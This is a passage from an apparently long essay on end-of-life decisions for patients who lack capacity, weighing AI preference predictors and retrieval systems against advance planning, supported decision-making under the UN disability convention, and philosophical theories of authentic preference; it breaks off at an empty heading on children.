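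Approving a sentence is different from approving a system. If the widow, at 69, had read "I would refuse a tracheostomy if I were unlikely to live at home again" and agreed with it, the sentence would be her instruction, whoever drafted it, just as a will drafted by a lawyer is still the client's will. If she had agreed only that doctors may consult a predictor, she would have authorised a method, much as people do when they name a relative to decide for them. That is also an act of will, and it answers a good part of Annoni's objection. But it isn't a decision about a tracheostomy, and a prediction two years later about a stroke she never considered would still be an inference.

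The value of her approval also depends on how much attention she gives it. Drafting tools are attractive because editing a draft is easier than writing one, but a tired person may accept fluent text that she would never have written. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools could nudge people towards particular choices, oversimplify difficult trade-offs and supply false information that users take to be reliable. Pope's review shows how little a signature can mean. As a precaution, the person could answer the questions before seeing the prediction, then consider where it differs from her answers.

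### The record of advance care planning

All of this helps only people who plan, and most people, like the widow, do not. Funer and Hempeler, who want more investment in planning, admit that its record is mixed. Many programmes have struggled to attract people or to get them to reflect in any depth. Some reach patients at the wrong stage of an illness, and hospitals vary in how well they build planning into their routines.

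The results of advance care planning are also disappointing among people who do take part. The review by Morrison and colleagues that Earp and colleagues cite found no evidence that planning brings care into line with patients' goals, influences medical decisions at the end of life, or improves how patients and families rate the care. The review also found no association between planning and later emergency visits, hospital stays or critical care. Starke and Jox, however, citing other research, call planning an alternative that has "amply proven its effectiveness" and say that it makes surrogates' judgments more accurate.

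Both claims could be true, because they concern different outcomes. A daughter may learn from a conversation what her mother wants without this changing her mother's care, perhaps because the doctor on duty never sees the record or because the illness develops in a way that nobody discussed.

The poor record weakens the suggestion that planning could make prediction unnecessary, but it doesn't weaken Buchanan and Brock's moral claim, just as a will keeps its authority even though other people die without one. Funer and Hempeler respond by calling for better tools, such as apps that simulate life after a serious illness, registries where hospitals can find a directive, and alerts that prompt doctors to discuss planning. A review they cite found that web-based programmes improved users' knowledge and communication and led more of them to document their wishes, but another found that American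 planning apps were "limited in both quality and scope". More documents would be welcome, but the disappointing results in Morrison's review arise later, when someone has to act on the documents. Funer and Hempeler accept that some patients will always arrive without instructions and that predictors could be valuable for them.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

For those patients, another option is to search for what they did say. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personal predictor can never improve on this. According to her, its supporters want the output to match what the patient would have chosen and to rest on the patient's own values instead of on statistics about other people. She thinks the predictor fails whether or not the patient's data contain relevant evidence of those values.

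If there is written evidence of what a patient wanted, her family and doctors can read it, so they don't need the model. They would also lose context by using the model, because fine-tuning reduces a message to small adjustments in the model's weights. People who see only the output can't tell who received the message, when the patient wrote it or whether she was joking. Earp and colleagues proposed extra training passes for important texts. Marchegiani replies that a developer who already knows which texts are important could show them to the family instead.

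The model still produces an answer when the evidence is missing. Marchegiani imagines a base model that has picked up a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. It might predict correctly for a patient with those habits, but only by using the same kind of correlation as a population predictor. Relatives could easily mistake a fine-tuned model's guess about people in general for something that came from the patient, a risk that is lower with a population predictor because it is openly statistical. Marchegiani adds that there is currently no reliable way to trace such an answer back to a particular message.

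Starke and Jox had raised the same worry about models falling back on their general training. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that can be addressed, because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning shifts a model, and they say only experiments will show which data dominate. That answer is reasonable if the patient wrote something relevant and the model's general training outweighs it, but stronger fine-tuning doesn't help if she wrote nothing relevant.

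Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. She left no directive. In the easy version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier, during a long and thoughtful discussion of a right-to-die case, that she could think of nothing worse than this condition. A predictor would probably get her preference right, but her family would learn more from the conversation.

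In the version Marchegiani considers most realistic, Alice spent most of her life in a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. She often repeated this in private conversations with her family and in public posts. Recently she began to doubt it and confided in a close friend, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view she expressed most often and predict that she would want to stay on life support.

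Suppose Alice wrote 200 messages against withdrawing life support, her old view, and five that express doubt. Each training pass then includes the old view forty times as often as the doubt. The developer could repeat the five messages forty times to even this out, but would first have to find them and judge that they matter more. A general rule wouldn't pick them out. Favouring private messages over public posts fails because Alice also expressed the old view in private messages to her family, and favouring recent messages fails because she was still telling her family the old view.

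Marchegiani goes too far when she says that fine-tuning takes no account of timing or context. A developer can leave the date and recipient in the training text, and the model can then learn that Alice writes one thing to her friend and another to her parents. Its prediction would depend on who seemed to be asking, which might be an improvement, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to believe. "Keep her alive" is also not clearly the wrong answer, because Alice had started to question her church's teaching, which is not the same as deciding to refuse life support. The problem is that her family would read one unqualified sentence and never learn that she had doubts.

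### Searching instead of predicting

Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a retrieval system. An operator first collects the patient's emails, messages and posts and splits them into short passages, each labelled with its date and source. A program called an embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Because the system searches by meaning, a question about life support can find an email about being "hooked up to machines", which a search for the exact words would miss.

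A clinician then enters a question, such as whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage. A language model rewrites the question as two statements, one saying that Alice would want this and one saying that she wouldn't. The system turns both statements into vectors and measures how close each passage is to each statement. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the statement's vector and p is the passage's. The cosine is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The system quotes the closest passages word for word, sorted into evidence for and against treatment, with the date, the source and a link to the original. The family and the doctors decide what to conclude from the evidence.

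In Marchegiani's sample output for Alice, the evidence against treatment includes an email to her sister about not wanting to live on machines, a group chat about her fear of ending up in a coma, and her registration as an organ donor. The evidence for treatment is a message about not wanting to leave her children, a comment that it would be terrible to pull the plug while there was still hope, and an email telling a new colleague that faith is a big part of who she is.

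Anyone can check these quotations against the originals, which is an advantage. But sorting them into evidence for or against treatment already requires interpretation. Registering as a donor mostly concerns what happens after death, and plenty of donors would want every chance to live. Plenty of religious people refuse treatment, so a system that files the email about faith under "for treatment" is relying on an assumption about religious people in general, the kind of reasoning Marchegiani wanted to avoid.

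The search may also bring up many of the same passages for the two opposite statements, because they differ by only a couple of words and their vectors may be close together. A language model would then have to sort the passages. Marchegiani accepts that the search will sometimes miss relevant material and would warn users about this. Limiting the number of quotations can also mislead users. If the system shows the top three on each side, Alice's 200 messages on one side and five on the other are both reduced to three, so a conviction she held for decades looks evenly matched with a recent doubt. This display hides how often she said something, which fine-tuning weights too heavily. Showing the totals would be an easy improvement.

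Retrieval can also find a decision the person actually made, which prediction cannot do. Marchegiani gives the example of a patient who decides she wants to be an organ donor after a long exchange of texts with a friend. Marchegiani counts this as a genuine act of self-determination that could satisfy even Annoni. It is more than a leaning, though the patient was talking to a friend and not instructing her doctors. In the widow's case, an email from the evening of her remark to her son might show whether she had made up her mind or was only upset.

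### Evidence that is scattered or indirect

Marchegiani's dilemma works best when the data contain either a clear statement or nothing useful. The widow's data probably fall between the two. Suppose she never wrote about ventilators, but six of her emails hint at how she might feel. In one she wrote that she hated needing help to wash during chemotherapy, and in another that she envied a cousin who died at home. Suppose also that people who would refuse the tracheostomy are 1.5 times as likely to write each of these things as people who would accept it. If the odds start even, one hint raises the probability of refusal to 60 per cent. Six independent hints multiply the odds by 1.5 six times, which gives about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. Her children could read all six emails, find none decisive and not realise that together they make refusal very likely.

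So a predictor can add something even when all the evidence is available to read. But if all six emails date from one miserable week, they may add little more to the calculation than a single email would. The figure of 1.5 must also come from other people's data, so the prediction would fall short of the second aim Marchegiani sets for predictors.

Marchegiani concedes in a note that whether a predictor can be accurate without direct evidence is an empirical question. She would require it to outperform both human surrogates and her retrieval system, probably by enough to make up for the loss of transparency. That is a fair test, although her system is still only a design.

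A developer could also combine the two approaches. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted people's survey answers from interviews with them. Marchegiani replies that those models had the interview in the prompt, that years of messages wouldn't fit in one, and that a fine-tuned model would almost certainly do worse. This is a good reason to avoid fine-tuning, but her own search method solves the problem of length. The system could retrieve the relevant passages, put them in the prompt, and show the family both the quotations and the estimate. Relatives could remove a passage and see whether the estimate changes. If the search found nothing, the system could decline to answer, which would avoid the worst part of the dilemma.

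Any system that quotes people will expose private matters, and Marchegiani acknowledges that hers is worse for privacy than a predictor. A search for Alice's views on life support might reveal an affair or her sexual orientation, along with the secrets of people who wrote to her. The problem is greatest where retrieval seems most useful, because the messages that a predictor would obscure are the ones Alice hid from her family, and the system would show them to her family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. That reviewer would then have to choose between revealing Alice's doubts to the people whose judgement she feared and letting them decide without knowing about those doubts.

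## The case for helping the person decide

Personal predictors and retrieval systems are both used after the patient has stopped taking part in the decision. Advocates of supported decision-making think families and hospitals often reach this point too soon, and they base their case on one article of the UN disability convention.

### A right that does not depend on ability

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and duties and to act on them, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. States must give people with disabilities access to the support they need to use their legal capacity, and must provide safeguards that respect "the rights, will and preferences of the person" (text of Article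 12 reproduced in Series and Nilsson, 2018, *Article 12 CRPD*). The convention does not define will or preferences, and philosophers disagree about how the two differ.

Most legal systems take the power to make a decision away from people who lack the mental ability to make it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects this practice in *General comment No. 1* (2014), its interpretation of the treaty it monitors, which carries weight but does not bind states. The Committee objects to tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information, like the one in the Mental Capacity Act. It argues that officials apply these tests in a discriminatory way and that assessors presume to know the inner workings of another person's mind. The second objection also applies to preference predictors, although a predictor only reports a probability and does not by itself remove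 anyone's right to decide.

### The best interpretation of will and preferences

Sometimes nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts. The Committee says that a "best interpretation of will and preferences" must then replace the best interest standard, but it gives little guidance on how to reach one. Catalina Devandas Aguilar, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on disability, was more specific in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2017). She treats best interpretation as a last resort and says it means working out what the person would have wanted. The evidence includes the preferences, values, attitudes and actions the person has shown, with or without words.

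For the widow, this is very close to substituted judgment. Her children would consider the same remark about the nursing home and the same two courses of chemotherapy, and a prediction might count as further evidence. The standards differ more for a conscious patient, such as the woman with dementia who now enjoys gardening and music. A surrogate using substituted judgment would try to decide as she would if she had capacity. An interpreter would also count the enjoyment she shows today, which does not depend on capacity.

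Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the best interpretation should be judged by the whole process of reaching it, not only by whether it is true. In one of his examples, a conversation produces the preference. A man asks his friend what he wants to eat, and the friend isn't sure. The man mentions that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the friend decides that fish would be perfect. In another example, a carer asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever a dependent person does something independent, but at no other time. After years of this, the person may really not want independence, so the carer's report of her wishes would be accurate. Skowron would still not call it the best interpretation, because the carer undermined her while obtaining it. His criteria include whether the interpreter offered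 new options and gave the person a chance to correct mistakes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates predictors by accuracy alone. A model trained on that person's messages would predict that she wants to stay dependent, and the prediction would count as accurate. The objection is weaker for the widow, because nobody can now change her wishes by asking about them. But Skowron points out that even a hypothetical question about what someone would want involves judgments about what matters. Her doctors could imagine her choosing in the first days after the stroke, or after six months of living with a tracheostomy. The two answers might differ, and her emails, however many there are, can't settle which one to use.

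### What a supportive system would do

The Special Rapporteur found that laws on supported decision-making generally let people appoint someone to help them understand information, evaluate the alternatives, communicate a decision and carry it out. Software could help with all four tasks without needing to predict the person's answer. It could explain a tracheostomy to a patient in short sentences and pictures, show her what daily life with one involves, turn her eye movements into text and send her answer to the ward.

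The UN Committee adds conditions written with human supporters in mind. People may refuse support or end it at any time, and they must be able to get it even if they communicate in unusual ways. Outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who doesn't follow the person's wishes. A communication device could meet these conditions if it had an off switch and kept a record that someone else could inspect. A predictor might also qualify if it only suggested an answer for the person to accept or reject, though the person might accept it out of tiredness, as they might with a tool that drafts directives.

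UN guidance on AI has not settled whether a model's predictions may represent a person's will at all. *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a UN background note for a conference of the treaty's member states, leaves this open because it never mentions Article 12. It warns about biased training data and unaffordable tools. It also says that people with disabilities must be able to make choices about their personal data and get support to understand and control its use. By that principle, somebody should have asked the widow about her emails while she could answer.

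### The dispute over substitute decisions

The Committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making entirely. It holds that offering support alongside guardianship is not enough, and that surrogates may not consent to treatment on behalf of people with disabilities.

The UN Committee's *Corrigendum* (2018) made this position stricter by changing "and" to "or" in the Committee's 2014 description of substitute decision-making. The description listed three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will; and decisions follow the person's supposed objective best interests. When all three were required, substituted judgment arguably escaped the ban, because a surrogate who faithfully followed a patient's wishes did not meet the third. Now that any one is enough, a decision by the widow's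 children would probably be prohibited however well they knew her, because they would get their authority from a statutory list after doctors found that she lacked capacity.

The Committee has not softened its position since. *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (International Disability Alliance, 2025) records it telling Finland to eliminate every form of substitute decision-making, although Finland had already reformed its guardianship law and created a support service. Governments have been much more cautious. According to the Special Rapporteur, thirteen attached reservations or declarations to limit Article 12 and related articles. Series and Nilsson wrote in 2018 that no state had completely abolished substitute decision-making. They explain that the negotiators left the text ambiguous, which allowed governments that could not imagine giving up guardianship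 to sign. People with dementia, perhaps the main group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in the negotiations.

*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a book on Article 12, defends substitute decisions as a last resort. It argues that human rights depend on one another, so refusing ever to decide for someone can deprive them of other rights. It gives the case of Alex, a 30-year-old man with an intellectual disability who refuses dental treatment because of a fear linked to childhood abuse. Without treatment, he will lose all his teeth and live mainly on pureed food, although gourmet meals are one of his great pleasures. He seems to believe that his teeth will heal by themselves.

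Defenders of the Committee can reasonably ask for more time, a different dentist or another way of explaining the danger. A predictor would not help much, because Alex's fear and his love of food are already plain. His supporters need to help him see that the two conflict. If every attempt fails, they must either accept the loss of his teeth or override his refusal.

The book's case of Jess is harder, because the supporter she prefers is harming her. She is 76, has advanced dementia and lives with her son, whom she has always favoured over her other children. He locks her in a laundry under the house, where police find her malnourished and soiled. She does not object. A model trained on her past statements might well predict that she wants to stay with him. The police can rescue her under ordinary laws against neglect, without deciding anything about her capacity, but someone then has to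 decide where she will live. That person must ask her what she wants, though her answer may not be enough to settle the question.

A ban on all substitute decisions is therefore hard to defend. The Committee's concern is still valid, because institutions can claim to have reached the last resort long before they have tried everything else. Quick predictions could make this worse, since a hospital that can get an estimate in ten seconds has less reason to spend an afternoon helping a patient communicate with a letter board.

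### Communication aids

The most developed support tools are for people who cannot rely on speech, and are known as augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) note in *It's Complicated* that people can speak at more than 150 words a minute, while some users of text-based aids manage about two. Developers have long tried to close this gap by predicting letters and words, and language models can now suggest whole sentences. A model might draw on the user's earlier writing, the conversation around her or suggestions from her conversation partner. In the design Frisch and colleagues describe for partners' suggestions, the user makes the final selection.

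That final say is less useful when corrections are slow. At two words a minute, a twelve-word objection takes six minutes, while accepting a nearly right sentence may take a single action. Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept larger predictions as they tire. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports that some users willingly gave up some control to get a joke out in time. A slightly wrong answer about a ventilator could be fatal, though, while a small error in a joke does little harm.

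In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) tested how this works for one person, lead author Tobias Weinberg, who has communicated by typing for more than a decade. He recorded his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. The team filtered out private or offensive messages, fine-tuned a language model on the rest, and put it in an app that he used for three months. He helped decide which messages to leave out, and he could accept part of the app's suggestions, ignore them or switch them off.

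Weinberg accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, partly because the app offered one after nearly every word. When he accepted a suggestion, he usually took all of it, and he rated his sense of control at 3.94 out of 5. The model explained his research well and mixed Spanish and English as he does. But he once accepted a phrase he had not originally intended to say, and over time he noticed the model's suggestions pulling conversations towards familiar subjects.

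The training data already left out part of how he normally expressed himself. He knew the app kept a record, so he swore less, avoided dark jokes, and went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. People who read his screen sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. On a hospital ward, a nurse could make the same mistake with a suggested "yes".

Weinberg is also an unusually capable user. He types on a full keyboard and helped design the system, and he and his colleagues limit their conclusions to literate people without cognitive impairments. His results show that a user with these abilities can keep control of a personal model, but they give little reason to expect the same of someone with dementia, who may not notice when a fluent sentence is wrong.

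### Tools for dementia and long-term care

*SocializeChat* (2025) describes a communication aid for older adults with speech impairments. The aid bases its sentences on personal memories and is meant to tailor them to the user's favourite topics and her closeness to the listener. Its designers were responding to earlier tools that made users keep correcting generated sentences, which could wear them out. Better personal data should reduce that work. But if a daughter supplies the memories, the user has to notice and correct her daughter's version of events as well as the model's mistakes.

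Some useful tools for people with dementia involve no prediction. In Talking Mats, a method based on picture cards, a helper asks about a topic such as meals or bathing, and the person places each card under a symbol that shows how she feels about it. She gives the answer herself and can correct it by moving the card. The helper still influences the result by choosing which topics and cards to offer.

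Software can also help before an illness takes away someone's capacity. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in advance care planning, lists three existing uses of AI: extracting preferences from records, predicting who needs a planning conversation and when, and guiding people through conversations about their values. The guided conversation comes closest to what Article 12 requires. The person describes their own values and can immediately reject a bad summary, as the widow could have done a year ago.

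Other systems would help officials decide who receives support. An assessor typically supplies the data, and the person being assessed can correct the result only if someone shows it to her. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) examines how experts and language models assess support needs in people with neurodevelopmental disorders. Manipulations meant to trigger two familiar errors of judgment did not significantly sway either group. The more serious problem was that eligibility decisions did not match the assessments of how well people functioned. The models also described needs mostly in medical terms. Psychologists stressed psychological, communicative and social needs, but only two models included these in their definitions, mainly in connection with basic needs or physical safety. An agency that relied on such a model might refuse someone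 the communication aid she would need to object to the decision.

### People who never had capacity

*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* describes Sesha, an adult with a severe to profound intellectual disability, drawing on the writings of her mother, the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha cannot speak or read. She forms deep relationships with her family and carers, and she loves music, above all Beethoven.

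Under substituted judgment, a surrogate would ask what Sesha would choose if she had capacity. But a woman with capacity would have lived a different life and might care about different things, so her imagined answer is a poor guide to what Sesha wants. Predictors have the same problem. Sesha has left no emails for a personal predictor to use, and a population predictor would depend on surveys that people like her cannot complete. A language model would have to rely on its default values or on her carers' notes.

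Under the usual order of standards, others would therefore go straight to deciding by Sesha's best interests. The UN Committee rejects that standard for adults, and it has a point, because Sesha has preferences now. If a treatment might lengthen her life but destroy her hearing, her delight in music is direct evidence of what she would lose, but not of how she would weigh that loss against extra years, a question she has probably never been able to consider. Someone has to make that judgment with her good in mind. Skowron would allow ideas about a person's good to influence an interpretation but not to determine the result.

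Technology could help by keeping a shared record of what Sesha seeks out, enjoys and resists. Her carers would write the entries, and people who know her from different settings could dispute them. Sesha could correct the record only through her reactions, so her carers would have to keep trying things and watching how she responds.

### When the person cannot respond at all

The obvious objection is that nobody can help an unconscious person decide. The Committee's best answer is that advance planning is a form of support. The widow could have had help writing a directive, and the Committee would have let her specify when it took effect. Her doctors should still check whether lighter sedation would allow her to respond. Even if it did, a squeeze of the hand would be weak evidence that she understood the choice.

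If she does not wake, other people will decide for her. *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* quotes the psychiatrist and ethicist Scott Kim, who says that we inevitably decide for others sometimes, "whether we acknowledge this or not". That is hard to deny here, since the doctors must either operate or withdraw the ventilator, and she cannot consent to either.

Calling their choice an interpretation of her will may hide this. Skowron reports several versions of the worry. Ward warned in 2011 of a supporter's own views "masquerading as the supported decision of the adult". Donnelly objects that applying the best interpretation standard means claiming knowledge that nobody has. Series doubts that coercing people on the grounds that others know their true will better than they do is any improvement on coercing them because they are found to lack capacity. A predictor would make it easier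 to claim such knowledge, because a doctor could cite a figure of 92 per cent against a patient who is shaking her head.

Skowron's limits on coercion would help in that situation. He imagines Iris, someone with recurrent depression who says she wants to die and refuses all help, although she sought help in earlier episodes. He would allow coercion only where the law would also allow it for people without disabilities. There must also be either a realistic prospect that she will later engage with support and might change her mind, or a real doubt about her wishes that someone could resolve afterwards. A high score from a predictor meets neither of these last two conditions.

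The limits do not help the widow, who has refused nothing and will have no chance to discuss the decision later if the doctors withdraw the ventilator. However carefully her children interpret her wishes, with or without a prediction, the record should name them as the people who decided and list the evidence they used. Calling the choice her own supported decision would leave nobody responsible for a mistake.

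## Which of a person's preferences are their own

Somebody has to decide which of the widow's wishes count as her own before a system can report them. Suppose four remarks in her emails are relevant to the tracheostomy. After visiting her friend in the nursing home, she wrote that she would rather die than live like that. During chemotherapy she told a cousin that she would put up with anything to see her grandchildren grow up, and on a bad night a week later she wrote that she wanted to stop the treatment. For years she has also written that old people should not be a burden to their families. Any way a developer weights these remarks assumes that some of them are closer to what she really wants.

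Philosophers treat the question of which preferences are a person's own as one about personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as a trait people can show in any part of their lives, not only where moral duties are at stake. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) notes that almost every judgement about a person's welfare assumes that her preferences are in some important sense her own. Parents, friends and accidents shape everyone's values, so an authentic preference has to pass some stated test other than being free of influence. The developer needs to know which test before deciding what to measure.

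### Endorsement on reflection

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) points out that other animals also have desires and make choices. But only humans seem to form second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. He describes an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act. When it does, he can meaningfully say that he took the drug against his will. A second addict has the same craving but doesn't care whether it moves him to act. On this account, a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to be the one she acts on.

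A predictor built on Frankfurt's test would look for what the widow thought about her own wishes. Her wish to stop chemotherapy would count for little if she wrote the next morning that she hoped never to give in to it. Emails and medical records rarely contain such thoughts, so a developer would have to ask. After each treatment choice, a questionnaire could ask whether she is content to feel that way. Her answer might still be wrong, because Frankfurt allows that people can deceive themselves about what they want.

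Appealing to second-order desires also leads to a regress. If a second-order desire makes a person's first desire her own, something must make the second-order desire her own, and a third-order desire would need the same explanation. Frankfurt later argued that a person can end the regress by committing herself decisively to a desire. Christman considers the interpretation that a commitment is decisive when there are objectively good reasons for the desire, so that she needs no further justification. He rejects it because her autonomy would then no longer depend on her own decisions and judgements.

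A more practical difficulty is that other people can shape how someone reflects on a desire, as well as the desire itself. Christman observes that brainwashers could leave someone with a perfectly coherent set of desires. Ordinary upbringing can do this more mildly. If the widow learned as a girl that a good mother never burdens her children, she may reflect on her wish not to be a burden and wholeheartedly approve of it.

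### How the preference arose

Christman therefore looks at the history of a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to the process. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

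To apply this, a system would need a record of how the widow came to hold her views and who encouraged them. The ten years of email start when she was 61, decades after she learned what a good mother does. Even a complete record wouldn't be enough, because she probably never examined how the wish developed. The system would have to predict how she would have reacted to a process she never noticed, then use that prediction, which nobody could check, to decide whether her wish counts.

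Mele also objects that the third condition covers only reflection on the desire's past. A person could have acquired a desire sensibly and now cling to it for no good reason. Christman told Mele privately that he would also require the person to be minimally rational in the present. Christman deliberately keeps this requirement weak, asking for little more than the absence of obvious inconsistency, because a demanding standard would let outsiders decide which desires are the person's own.

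### Deprivation and pressure

Christman's test works better than Frankfurt's for preferences that people have adapted to bad circumstances. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, a man who has waited two years for home help may tell an assessor that he doesn't want any. A model trained on his statements would correctly predict that he will decline it. He may also approve of his own modesty, which would satisfy Frankfurt's test. But if he would object on realizing that the long wait had led him to want less, his preference fails Christman's first condition. Skowron's carer produced a similar preference through pressure, by undermining a dependent person's confidence until she no longer wanted independence.

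Adaptation is not always a fault. Someone who has lived with a ventilator for six months may like her life much more than she expected. A healthy observer might suspect sour grapes, while she would say that she has learned something. Elster distinguishes the two by checking whether the old desire returns when the option becomes available again. An agency can run this test for the man by offering him help that starts next week. Nobody can run it for the widow. A developer who assumed that contentment with disability is always adaptation would discard the testimony of the people who know most about it.

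### A settled will and a passing preference

Article 12 of the disability convention protects both will and preferences without defining either. The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes that a person's will consists of relatively enduring and deeply held commitments, while a preference is what the person says they want now. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, he gives priority to the will. On his view, a man with bipolar disorder can write, while well, that doctors should treat him during his next episode even if he objects.

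Szmukler's test is the easiest of the three to turn into a calculation. A developer could date every remark and give more weight to views a person repeats across years and moods. The widow's line about being a burden would then count for much more than what she said on her bad night. But people also repeat habits and platitudes for decades, and they sometimes change their minds. This method would rank Alice's years of religious messages above the doubts she had only recently confided to a friend.

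Deciding whether a new wish comes from an illness, a mood or a change of mind takes psychiatric or moral judgement, and can't be done from dates alone. Skowron uses the phrase "do whatever you like" to show how much the meaning of even a short remark depends on context. A boss who says it may trust an employee to work alone, while a patient who says it to a nurse may feel coerced. People interpret such remarks using what they already know of the speaker's values, which they learned from other remarks. A system that estimates a person's settled will has to make the same kind of interpretation, even if its output looks like a count.

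Authenticity may also come in degrees. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, discuss an argument by Brudney, who rates a patient's values on four scales: how well they hold together over time, how well they fit one another at a given time, how far the patient affirms them on reflection, and how committed the patient is to them. He compares a devout, lifelong Jehovah's Witness with a recent convert who is not particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. Brudney would treat the first patient's hypothetical refusal as close to decisive, but might give the second's relatively little weight.

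A predictor could report 95 per cent for both men, because the figure measures only how likely each is to refuse. If Brudney is right, the doctors also need to know how much the refusal matters to the patient. While the convert is awake and capable, he has the same right to refuse as the devout man, and nobody may give his refusal less weight because he changes religion often. An uncomfortable consequence of Brudney's approach is that the convert would lose this protection when he became unconscious.

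### The choice she would make or the one that fits her values

Schwan asked whether a personal predictor should predict what a patient would actually choose or what fits her values. Earp and colleagues chose values, so that the predictor would not reproduce a choice made in panic or from weakness of will. They think that if a needle phobia kept a patient from consenting to intravenous drugs while she had capacity, doctors should not withhold the drugs for that reason alone after she loses capacity. They expect a patient's choices and values to agree in most cases.

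Whether a system is meant to predict choices or values still matters for testing. Suppose 100 people answer a question about an injection, and ten of them would refuse it because of a phobia, although their values favour having it. A perfect predictor of choices would score 100 per cent against their answers, while a perfect predictor of values would score only 90, even though it did what its designers intended. To score it fairly, researchers would need an independent record of which ten refusals went against the person's values.

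Somebody therefore has to supply a theory of which preferences are mistakes. The needle phobia is an easy case by Frankfurt's test, because most people who have one would gladly be rid of it. The widow's horror of the nursing home is much harder, because it might be a passing shock or it might express a lifelong dislike of depending on others. A patient who distrusts hospitals because one of them mistreated his father might have an irrational fear or a reasonable one. If a developer instructs a language model to ignore irrational fears, the model will apply whatever notion of irrationality it acquired in training, and the family will see only the corrected answer.

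The phobic patient could have refused the drip while awake, and her doctors would have had to accept her refusal. A values-based prediction would support giving it to her as soon as she could no longer object. A decent defence of this is that an unconscious patient won't experience the needle she feared. But that defence appeals to her welfare, and it doesn't extend to fears about what happens afterwards. If the widow dreads years of dependence, being unconscious today doesn't remove the reason for her dread.

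Earp and colleagues are right that copying a person's panic would be a poor way to respect her. Their position would be safer if the system corrected only the fears she had disowned, and reported its predictions with and without the correction when they differ. The children would then read that their mother would probably refuse treatment, although her stated values lean towards it, and could ask why.

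### When the person changes

All of this becomes harder when the person's outlook changes along with her abilities. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with serious and permanent dementia who appears to be happy. Suppose that Margo, like the woman who came to enjoy gardening and music, had signed a directive while well that refused life-saving treatment, and that she now has an infection antibiotics would cure.

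Dworkin distinguishes between experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, and critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by their own convictions. Margo can no longer form or revise such convictions, but he thinks she still has an interest in a life that fits the ones she held. She exercised her autonomy when she made her earlier decision about exactly this situation. He concludes that respecting her autonomy requires her doctors to follow that decision, even though she is enjoying herself.

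The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disputes nearly every step of this argument. She doubts that most people organise their lives around convictions about their life as a whole, since many take things as they come. She adds that people who sign directives about dementia often know little about living with it. In her view, the law should protect the patient's present interests from an earlier choice whose purpose the patient can no longer understand. Psychological evidence gives Dresser some support. The American Bar Foundation's *Balancing Past vs Future Values in Decision-Making* (2020) reports that people predict their future feelings poorly and may bind themselves to commitments they no longer welcome.

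Developers take a side in this dispute when they choose where a predictor's training data ends, even if they choose for technical convenience and don't realise it. If a model is trained only on what Margo wrote before her illness, its predictions will fit Dworkin's view. If the data also includes her carers' notes on her good days, they will lean towards Dresser's. Earp and colleagues side with Dworkin in aiming to predict the preferences patients held when they were last autonomous, but they say clinicians should also find out what the patient wants now, and that this may deserve weight in its own right.

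In *Dementia & Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Kelly Ann Cunningham proposes that end-of-life planning should centre on a person's legacy, meaning the relationships, experiences and values that shape her life story and what she leaves behind. This resembles Dworkin's concern for the whole life, but Cunningham also wants carers to treat decline as a natural part of that life, so the years of contented dementia belong to the story too. Her approach gives families better questions to discuss, but it doesn't settle whether Margo should have the antibiotics.

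Dworkin's argument is strongest when a patient knew what she was refusing and has no present view that conflicts with that refusal. It is much weaker if Margo says she wants the medicine. Her doctors would then be withholding a simple cure from a happy woman who is asking for it, because her earlier self, who had only imagined her present life, refused it. An old form would not be enough to justify that, and a prediction based on her old emails would justify it even less.

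### Children

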